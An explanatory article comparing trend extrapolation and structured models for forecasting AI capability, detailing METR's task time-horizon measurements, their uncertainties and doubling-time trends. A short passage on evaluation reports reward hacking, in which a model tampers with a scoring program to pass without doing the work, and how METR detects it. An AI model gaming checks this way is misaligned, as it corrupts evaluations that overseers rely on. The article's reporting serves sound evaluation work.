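# Forecasting AI capability: extrapolating task time horizons compared with structured models of compute, investment and algorithmic progress

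## Two ways to forecast AI capability

AI capability forecasting means estimating what AI systems will be able to do, and by what date. Most of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, which a few companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build at great expense. Forecasters use two main methods. In trend extrapolation, they extend the past trend of one measured quantity, such as a test score, without modelling what drove it. In structured modelling, they write equations that link the inputs of AI development (computing power, money and research labour) to capability, and use them to calculate future capability.

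Statisticians faced the same choice long before AI. *Forecasting data and methods*, a section of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's forecasting textbook, illustrates it with the hourly electricity demand of a hot region in summer. An "explanatory" model predicts demand from the temperature, the strength of the economy, the population, the hour and the day of the week, while a time series model uses only past demand. The textbook's four reasons for preferring the time series model also apply to AI: the forecaster may not understand the system well enough to write the equation; the explanatory model's inputs, such as future temperatures, must be forecast first; the client may only want to know what will happen, not why; and the time series model may be more accurate.

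### What forecasters measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. One well-known example, MMLU, is a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects. The best accuracy on it rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024, compared with about 90% for human experts, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field for the research organisation RAND.

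Benchmark scores given as percentages are hard to extrapolate because they cannot pass 100, so the curve flattens near the top even if models keep improving. Forecasters therefore prefer scales with no ceiling. The most used is the time horizon, measured by the evaluation organisation METR. It is the task length, in human expert time, at which a model is predicted to succeed with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Another is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI estimates from a model's results on many benchmarks. Some forecasters instead track uplift, which is how many times faster people do a given kind of work with AI assistance.

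### Compute, algorithms and effective compute

A company trains a model by running enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers a little at each step. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, not the number per second.

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability.

Effective compute combines the two. Forty litres in a car that goes twice as far on each litre are worth eighty litres in the old car. In the same way, a forecaster picks a base year, asks how many times more efficient today's methods are than the methods of that year, and multiplies:

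effective compute = training compute × efficiency of the algorithms relative to the base year

Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an explainer of one early structured model, puts it as compute adjusted for progress in software.

The car comparison is imperfect because capability has no agreed unit like the kilometre. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group that publishes forecasts of this kind, pointed out in August 2026 that nobody can define effective compute without first choosing a measure of capability, because efficiency means the compute needed to reach an equal level on that measure. The group also increasingly doubts that a single number for training compute determines how capable a model is. Structured models still use effective compute because they need a common unit for hardware and algorithmic progress.

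### Reading a doubling time off a straight line

A hypothetical benchmark measures the longest program, in lines, that each year's best model can write without a mistake. Its scores in four successive years are 100, 200, 400 and 800.

On ordinary graph paper these points make a curve that gets steeper and steeper, since the yearly gains are 100, then 200, then 400 lines. A logarithmic scale spaces its marks differently. Equal distances up the axis stand for equal multiplications, so the step from 100 to 200 is exactly as tall as the step from 400 to 800, and the four points fall on a straight line. In symbols, if L is the score, L₀ its starting value, t the time and D the doubling time, then

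L = L₀ × 2^(t/D), and so log₂ L = log₂ L₀ + t/D.

The second equation describes a straight line with slope 1/D, the number of doublings per unit of time. On the graph, the doubling time is the time between any point on the line and the point where the value is twice as large, which here is one year. Real data are seldom this neat, but the doubling time is still the elapsed time divided by the number of doublings. A tenfold rise over 40 months is log₂ 10, or about 3.3, doublings, which gives a doubling time of about 12 months.

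Growth with a constant doubling time is exponential and appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, the growth is superexponential and the line bends upward. If each takes longer, the line flattens.

### One benchmark, two forecasters

Two forecasters now want to know when a model will write a faultless program of 12,800 lines.

One of them extends the line, using only four data points. Going from 800 to 12,800 is a factor of 16, or four doublings, which takes four years at one doubling a year. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Epoch AI describes this method as drawing a line and extending it "as far as you dare", and remarks with some surprise that it works well enough to count as state of the art.

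The other forecaster starts from the inputs. Suppose that over the last two years companies quadrupled their spending on the largest training run, chip prices fell so that each dollar bought twice as many operations, and researchers found methods 8 times as efficient. Effective compute therefore grew by a factor of 4 × 2 × 8 = 64. The score quadrupled over the same two years, which suggests that each eightfold increase in effective compute doubles the score. If the inputs keep growing at the same rate, the answer is again four years.

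The two forecasters agree when each input keeps growing exponentially at its past rate, because the product of those inputs then also grows exponentially, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Their forecasts diverge only when an input departs from its past trend, as in the lower rows of this table (all its figures are invented, like the rest of the example).

| Growth over each two years | Spending | Operations per dollar | Algorithms | Effective compute | Doubling time of the score | Years to 12,800 lines |
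|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything as before | ×4 | ×2 | ×8 | ×64 | 1 year | 4 |
| Spending stops growing | ×1 | ×2 | ×8 | ×16 | 1.5 years | 6 |
| AI speeds up the research | ×4 | ×2 | ×32 | ×256 | 9 months | 3 |

The bottom row is a crude model of research feedback, in which better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. It understates the effect because the speed-up would keep growing in a real feedback loop. The middle row probably overstates progress. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so frozen spending would also slow improvements in algorithms. A fuller model would connect those two columns.

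Extending a line through past scores gives four years in all three cases, because the line has no term for spending. The forecaster assumes that the forces behind the trend, whatever they are, will keep adding up to the same pace. This is a weaker assumption than that each force stays the same, since a slowdown in spending and a burst of good ideas can cancel out. But it still covers the whole future path, and Sarma and colleagues consider it the method's main limit because extrapolation presumes continuity and cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

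The structured forecaster assumes more, because three input forecasts replace one line and each can be wrong. The forecaster must also assume a rule that turns inputs into scores, and the invented history doesn't contain enough information to pick one. Spending, chip prices and algorithms all improved together, so the four scores fit the rule about effective compute perfectly. They fit equally well a rule that the score rises in proportion to spending alone, with chips and algorithms contributing nothing, because spending and the score both quadrupled. The two rules disagree about what happens if spending freezes, which is the kind of question a structured model is built to answer. Under the second rule, progress would stop and the models would never reach 12,800 lines.

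A causal model predicts how much the output would change if somebody changed one input and left the others alone. A good fit to past data does not establish that such a prediction is right, so the forecaster needs other evidence, such as experiments in which researchers train a series of models by the same methods with different amounts of compute. These experiments have produced scaling laws, which are regular curves that relate compute and data to performance. They pin down some of the equations in a structured model, but other parts rest on much weaker evidence. For example, some structured models set the compute that human-level AI would need by comparison with the human brain. Sarma and colleagues note that estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and that modest changes in such assumptions can move a forecast by decades.

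A causal model is worth this trouble to a reader who has a decision to make. Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers have made little use of forecasts partly because they can't tell from a probability alone whether their actions would change it. They want forecasters to answer conditional questions instead, such as how the expected dates would change under different levels of investment or different diplomatic arrangements.

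### The milestones

People argue about when AI will reach particular milestones, since companies and governments don't make decisions based on how long a program AI can write without errors. Two milestones recur in the recent literature, both from the AI Futures Project.

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an AI counts as an Automated Coder (AC) if a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is a thought experiment, so a model can qualify without any company laying anyone off.

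The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. It differs from the Automated Coder mainly in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning the right things from them. With an Automated Coder, a company could write the code for its experiments far faster, but people might still have to decide which experiments should get computing power.

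Older forecasts use a different target. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, used a "superhuman coder". Under the definition in its supplement, the *Takeoff Forecast*, an AI company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's top coder. The AI Futures Project considers this a somewhat stronger requirement than the Automated Coder, so forecast dates for the two are not directly comparable.

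All three milestones are reached when such a system first exists, most likely inside the company that built it. Public release may come later, and measurable effects on the economy later still. Sarma and colleagues attribute a good deal of apparent disagreement to these delays, since a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's dates have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company holding it back.

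No benchmark marks the point at which a milestone is reached, so both kinds of forecaster have to judge which score, or how much effective compute, would amount to an Automated Coder. More careful extrapolation or modelling doesn't remove the need for that judgement. Epoch AI warns of "streetlighting", which means extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure. Adjusting a small language model is a tidy test task, whereas a researcher's job is closer to running five projects at once across a million lines of code, with no clear criterion of success. The tests behind the time horizon don't capture much of that work.

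### Why the dates matter

An AI company that had a Superhuman AI Researcher could hand AI research over to AI. Lifland and colleagues argue that companies are not on track to align such a system (make it reliably pursue what its developers intend), and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. If they are right, the safety work has to be finished before the milestone arrives. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, reasons similarly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he calls for slower gains in capability so that work to prevent risks can keep up, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes that legislation include speed limits on AI that improves itself.

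Governments take longer to act than companies. Amodei (2026) observes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can need several years to act, long enough for AI to go from an amusing toy to something that reshapes every area of policy. Legislators who want a law in force before AI reaches a milestone therefore have to start well ahead of it, when the only evidence is a forecast. Some officials do read forecasts. US Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*).

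*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes having companies disclose how they divide their computing power, then capping the share used to make models more capable. The rest would go to customers and safety research. Whether this is worth doing depends on how long a cap of, say, 15% would delay AI taking over AI research. A predicted date isn't enough to estimate that delay, so forecasters need a structured model.

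## How a task time horizon is measured

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon. METR, a nonprofit, times skilled people on a set of tasks and has each AI model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve reaches a chosen success rate.

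### Tasks and human times

The tasks come from three collections. HCAST contains software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that take people between 1 minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench contains machine learning research engineering problems, each rated at 8 hours. Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) contains single-step tasks that take 1 to 30 seconds, which METR added to also measure models from before 2023.

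One three-second task is to pick out the shell script (a file of commands for the computer) from four file names. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A task of just under an hour is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and write a program that does it. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster without losing any of its functions. Every task is self-contained and has a result that a program can score.

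METR pays professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. These professionals have about five years' experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. For the original study, METR collected more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded.

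A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If one person takes 1 hour and another takes 9, the geometric mean is 3 hours, while the ordinary average is 5. The geometric mean suits a scale on which each step multiplies the time by the same amount, because a person who takes three times as long as is typical cancels out one who takes a third as long.

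When nobody attempted a task, or too few people succeeded, METR uses an estimate of the human time by a researcher or outside expert. It did so for 21 tasks in the original suite, and the share of tasks with estimated times grew as METR added more. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the data and reported that 29% of tasks in the enlarged suite had estimated times, and that a typical task had about four human attempts.

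### Running the models

A language model by itself only produces text, so METR connects it to a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands and shows it the results. Before the real test, METR tries out scaffolds on a small separate set of tasks and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. Each model now gets six independent runs at each task, compared with about eight in the original study, within limits on time and on how much text it may process, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

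Each run counts as a pass or a failure. When a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at a human level of performance. For RE-Bench, this is the average score people reached in attempts of seven to nine hours.

A model can get a passing score without doing the work, for instance by tampering with the scoring program. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR searches the run records for it using language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several human reviewers then examine the suspicious runs and correct the scores. The whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks.

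### From passes and failures to a horizon

For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1:

p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is the human time for the task. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The fitting program finds the h and β that make the model's record of passes and failures most probable. It divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as 4 unrelated ones.

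The same curve is easier to work with as odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

Suppose a fit gives a hypothetical model h = 4 hours and β = 1. Its odds of success on a 4-hour task are 1 to 1. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so h/t must be 4, which makes the 80% horizon 1 hour. This is much shorter than 4 hours because halving the length of a task only doubles the odds. For the same reason, the model still has a 20% chance on a 16-hour task.

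With β = 2/3 the curve is flatter. Each halving of task length multiplies the odds of success by only about 1.6, so it takes three halvings to reach 4 to 1. The 80% horizon drops to 30 minutes, while the 50% horizon stays at 4 hours. If h is the 50% horizon, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so the 80% horizon isn't a separate measurement. In a note on the limitations of its method, METR (2026) points out that getting better at hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because it flattens the whole curve. A few careless mistakes on very easy tasks also flatten the curve, because the logistic fit predicts almost certain success on them.

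In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) showed that better results on short tasks can lower a model's 50% horizon. METR edited the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

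### What a two-hour horizon means

A time horizon is measured in hours of human work. People often take it to be how long an AI can work unattended, but the time the AI spends does not enter the calculation. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in half an hour, or it might run for a whole day and fail.

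A model also cannot lengthen its time horizon by doing many short tasks in a row. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR intends its long tasks to have steps that depend on each other, such as debugging a complicated system where each repair exposes the next fault.

The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that differ widely. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a user who repeats a task with such a model will often get the same outcome each time.

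The human in the comparison is also new to the project. METR suggests thinking of a recent hire or a freelance contractor, because an employee who already knows the code would often need much less time. This measurement does not establish how well the horizon applies to ordinary jobs.

### Three task suites

The original suite of March 2025, now called Time Horizon 1.0 (TH1.0), had 170 tasks: 97 from HCAST, 7 from RE-Bench and 66 from SWAA. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical essay, counted only 14 tasks of between 1 and 4 hours, the range that the best models' time horizons passed through during 2025. Being good at a few of those 14 tasks could therefore have raised a model's measured time horizon a lot.

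Models were also approaching the upper limit of the task suite. METR (2026) explained in its February 2026 progress report that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people 8 hours or less. In January, METR (2026) had released TH1.1, which kept the method but raised the number of tasks to 228 (157 from HCAST, 5 from RE-Bench and the same 66 from SWAA). The number of tasks of 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the confidence intervals for the strongest models, though no task was longer than 30 hours.

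This extra room lasted a few weeks. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, and METR's Ajeya Cotra reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that, of the 19 tasks rated at more than 8 hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time and 4 reliably. When a model rarely fails a test, the results can show that it is capable but give little information about how capable it is.

METR's third task suite, TH2, is part of its 20 November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In the rest of the title, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult. TH2 adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the technology site Paktechstan.

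Longer tasks are expensive to time, since four attempts at a one-week task take a month of skilled labour and some will fail. Cotra also doubts that task length is still a meaningful concept at this scale. A month-long project, unlike debugging one failing test, can be split among several people, and perhaps most projects that take many person-months are bundles of tasks of a few weeks each. If so, a model that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on a project of any size, with some copies managing others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed instead measuring the calendar time a large team would need, arguing that it reflects the part of the work that can't be divided.

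### The measured horizons

The table gives METR's measurements for selected models that were among the best of their time. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from METR's GPT-5 report, as quoted in a 2025 comment by tdo in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page. The figure for GPT-6 Astra, which Faisal attributes to reporting by The Information, is much less precise than the others.

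| Model | Released | Suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | TH1.0 | 2 seconds | under 1 second |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | TH1.0 | 9 seconds | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | TH1.0 | 36 seconds | 10 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | TH1.1 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | TH1.0 | 59 minutes | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | TH1.0 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes |
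| GPT-5 | August 2025 | TH1.0 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | TH1.0 | 4.8 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | TH1.1 | about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours) | just over 1 hour |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | TH2 | about one working week | – |

Even the same model can get different readings. Kwa and colleagues put o3 at around 110 minutes, not 92.

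METR calculates its confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means re-estimating the time horizon many times from random resamples of the data. For each resample, it draws task families, then tasks within them, then runs, and fits a new curve. The 95% interval contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. These intervals often reach a factor of two in either direction. The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, running from most of a working day to more than a working week, because so few tasks were hard enough to show where the model's success rate fell below half.

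Errors of this kind mostly affect all models together. If METR happened to pick tasks that were easy for AI, every model's measured horizon would be too long. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope of the trend more than the horizon of any one model.

METR first published a 50% time horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes for Opus 4.6. On 3 March 2026, it corrected a mistake in its fitting program, which lowered the estimate to 11 hours 59 minutes. The program had penalized steep slopes, a common statistical technique called regularization, and this made every curve a little too flat. The strongest models passed most of the suite, so their curves fell to 50% only near the longest tasks, and the flattening moved that point to even longer tasks. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

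On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the TH1.1 task suite. A forecaster who used such a measurement as the latest point in a trend would be relying largely on the shape of the fitted curve.

### How much the levels depend on the analysis

In its March note, METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, as the results for Opus 4.6 illustrate. About 15% of the TH1.1 tasks are public, including all five from RE-Bench. Removing the public tasks changed most models' 50% horizons by 5 to 10%, but it reduced Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 passed every run of one task that Opus 4.5 had failed every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6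 does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere, so METR suspects that the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

The shape of the curve matters less for the 50% horizon than for the 80% one. METR tried about ten other ways of relating success to task length. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent statistical analysis, instead finds the 80% horizons about ten times too long. It argues that tasks of the same length differ widely in difficulty, and that the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. Because critics disagree even about the direction of the error, any particular 80% figure deserves little weight.

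Nguyen and Fithian question METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced it with a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty, shared by all 26 models in the data. Their version was better than METR's logistic formula at predicting results that had been left out of the fitting. The curve was close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat, meaning that tasks in this range are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

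The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that, in METR's data, the easy version of the contributor's task takes 18 hours and the hard version takes 10.

Such noise biases the horizons of the strongest models upwards. The longest recorded task times are disproportionately likely to be too long by chance, and a model that solves those tasks gets credit for the exaggerated length. METR tried to estimate the bias by adding extra noise to the data, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This suggested that correcting for the noise could lower the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30%, although METR could not rule out any reduction from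 0 to 60%. As a simpler check, METR treated every task over 8 hours as an 8-hour task, which lowered recent 50% horizons by only 10 to 15%.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis from late November by the LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler (2026), carries the uncertainty in human task times through the whole calculation. Doing so widened the confidence intervals by only 14%, because random errors in more than 200 task lengths largely cancel out. Systematic errors do not cancel out, so if all of METR's times were off in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 up or down.

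ErnestScribbler also included the failed human attempts, which METR leaves out. Someone who gives up after six hours would presumably have needed longer to finish, so averaging only the successful times underestimates the task's length. Including the failures raised horizons by 28 to 47%. METR's noise correction lowers them by a similar amount, so there is no good reason to shift the published levels much in either direction.

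Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. Multiplying every task length by the same factor raises or lowers the whole trend line without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that could change the slope and that METR's public data cannot rule out. If so, the long tasks would look shorter than they are relative to the easy ones, and true horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows.

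### Inferring task length from model results

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimates task difficulty without timing people, which can be slow, costly and noisy. It starts from only a record of which models solved which tasks across several benchmarks, and applies item response theory, a technique from educational testing. This gives every model an ability score θ and every task a difficulty score b, chosen so that a model has an even chance of solving a task when θ equals b. Tasks that only the best models solve get a high b. The resulting scale has no units.

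To express difficulty in units of time, Liu and colleagues compared the difficulty scores of METR's 170 original tasks with their human times. The logarithm of human time rose roughly linearly with difficulty, which accounted for 81% of its variation. Each extra point of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. Using this relationship, the researchers could estimate human times for tasks nobody had timed and convert a model's ability score into a time horizon.

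The method's predictions agreed well with both SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults that people had sorted into broad time categories, and Cybench, a set of security challenges with recorded human solving times. The calculated horizons doubled about every six months, close to the seven months in METR's original paper.

That agreement supports the trend in horizons more than their absolute lengths. BRIDGE converts to hours using METR's human times, so if those were all twice as long as they should be, BRIDGE's horizons would be too. The straight-line conversion also does not capture the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes.

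The method is also harder to apply to the strongest models, because a task that no model has solved could be slightly or vastly too hard, and the results give almost no way to tell which. Liu and colleagues left such tasks out of their Cybench analysis. BRIDGE can extend human time estimates to many more benchmarks, but it can't estimate how long a person would take on tasks just beyond the reach of current models.

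## Extending the trend by calendar date

METR's best-known chart plots the time horizons of leading models, on a logarithmic scale, against their release dates. The points lie close to a straight line, and the simplest forecast of AI capability extends it. The argument has three premises:

1. The time horizon tracks one underlying ability.
2. The logarithm of the horizon has risen in a straight line with release date.
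3. Whatever caused the rise will keep causing it at the same pace.

If all three hold, dating a milestone takes one line of arithmetic. A horizon that starts at h₀ and doubles every D months reaches a length H after

D × log₂(H / h₀) months.

Past measurements can test whether there is a single ability and whether the trend line is straight, but they can't establish whether the causes of the trend will continue, which depends largely on the supply of computing power.

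### From twelve hours to a working month

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours when it came out in February 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year. Going from 12 hours to 167 is a factor of 13.9, or 3.8 doublings. At 7 months per doubling, the horizon would reach a working month in about 27 months, in May 2028. At 3.6 months per doubling, it would take about 14 months, until April 2027.

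The starting point matters as much as the doubling time. The table repeats the calculation from both ends of Opus 4.6's 95% interval and from its 80% horizon.

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doublings to 167 hours | Months needed at 7 per doubling | Months needed at 3.6 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours (bottom of the interval) | 5.0 | 35 | 18 |
| 12 hours (central estimate) | 3.8 | 27 | 14 |
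| 66 hours (top of the interval) | 1.3 | 9 | 5 |
| About 1 hour (80% horizon) | 7.4 | 52 | 27 |

The fast doubling time at 80% reliability gives the same date as the slow doubling time at 50%. The bottom row assumes that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same pace, and METR finds their trends very similar.

Starting the extrapolation from the fitted line is safer than starting from the newest record, because a record-setting model is more likely than most to have been measured too high by chance. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours. Those two points alone would give a doubling time of two months.

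### How fast the horizon has doubled

In a rough check using three models, the time horizon grew exponentially both before and after GPT-4, but faster after. It rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in February 2019 to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, which is 6.9 doublings in 49 months, or one every 7.1 months. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, it doubled another 7.5 times in 35 months, or once every 4.7 months.

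METR fits a line to all models that set a record at release. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026), which introduced the enlarged task suite, compares the doubling times from the old and new suites. 95% intervals are in brackets where METR gave them.

| Models released from | Old suite (TH1.0) | New suite (TH1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
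| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR rounds the top row to 7 months, although 196 days is closer to 6.5. The other rows for the new suite equal 4.3 and 2.9 months.

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues uses the longer TH2 tasks, and Faisal gives its doubling time as roughly 3.6 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. METR's own figure in March 2025 was a doubling every seven months. Faisal and Newsroom America both say that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, which is closer to METR's later fits to recent models.

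A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is much shorter than that of the long-run trend but longer than the 89 days METR found in January for models since 2024. The newest figure therefore supports continued fast growth but not a further speed-up, though the tasks changed between the two estimates, so the comparison is rough.

### Why the slope moves

The start date has the largest effect. On the new suite, moving it from 2019 to 2024 cuts the doubling time by more than half. A late start usefully excludes models built with older methods, but it leaves few data points. A forecaster who picks the start date after looking at the chart will also tend to pick the place where the line seems to bend.

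Changing the tasks also changes the slope of the trend. With the start fixed at 2023, the new suite shortened the doubling time by a fifth. METR attributed this to lower horizons for older models and higher horizons for newer ones. The measured horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. Together, the changes made the trend steeper, even though most of the individual changes were within the models' confidence intervals. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so have a slightly different trend.

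METR had also measured human times for only 5 of the new suite's 31 tasks that take people 8 hours or more, and it estimated the rest. If those estimates were too long, the strongest models would look more capable than they are, and the recent trend would look too steep. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, though, uncertainty in the human times hardly changed the doubling time.

The trend also depends on which models are included. METR re-measured only 14 of the 33 models from the old suite, partly because companies had withdrawn some of them. It carried over the old measurements for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The near-identical figures in the top row of the table are therefore weak evidence that the suites agree, since both lines share their three earliest points. Those points also have the most influence on the slope because they are furthest from the middle of the chart.

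Companies also release models more often than they used to, which can look like faster progress if every new record counts as a separate point. To guard against this, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) prepares the data in four ways and reaches the same main conclusions with each. One version keeps only the main numbered releases of three companies, and another fills in a value for every day by drawing straight lines between records.

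### Was the speed-up a one-off?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt problems many times and reinforcing whatever led to good results. It works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. In 2024 companies began to release models trained heavily in this way, called reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer.

One explanation for the faster trend is that companies were expanding reinforcement learning from a very small base. If reinforcement learning is 1% of the cost of training a model, a company can do ten times as much and add only 9% to the total. If it is already half the cost, doing ten times as much multiplies the total by 5.5. Once reinforcement learning is a large part of the budget, it can grow only about as fast as the budget does, and progress should slow.

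Even a temporary speed-up would leave a lasting lead. If the horizon doubled every 3.5 months for two years and then returned to doubling every 7 months, it would stay about ten times longer than the old trend predicts, which is a lead of two years. But because growth would be back at the old rate, the right forecast from February 2026 would be 27 months to reach a horizon of one working month, rather than the 14 months expected if the faster pace continued.

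The data available in August 2025 fitted this account fairly well. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT 5 and 2025 so far* (2025), an essay on the Alignment Forum, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. It noted that the 2025 figure could come from a single jump when OpenAI released o3 in April, with progress close to the historical rate afterwards. It forecast a doubling time of about 170 days over the next two years.

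Later models make a quick return to the old pace less likely. On the TH1.1 suite, o3 has a horizon of 2 hours, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours just under ten months later. That is one doubling every 3.8 months, measured from after the supposed jump. However, this estimate uses only two models, and if the true horizon of Opus 4.6 were at the bottom of its interval, the doubling time would be seven months.

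Epoch AI's analysis is also evidence against a single jump. The curve that did best overall had separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and the line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. A single jump would explain the higher start but not the steeper slope, while an expansion still under way when Epoch did its analysis would explain both. Epoch also cautions that reinforcement learning grew over the same few months as the computing power models use while answering, so the timing alone isn't enough to tell which of them mattered.

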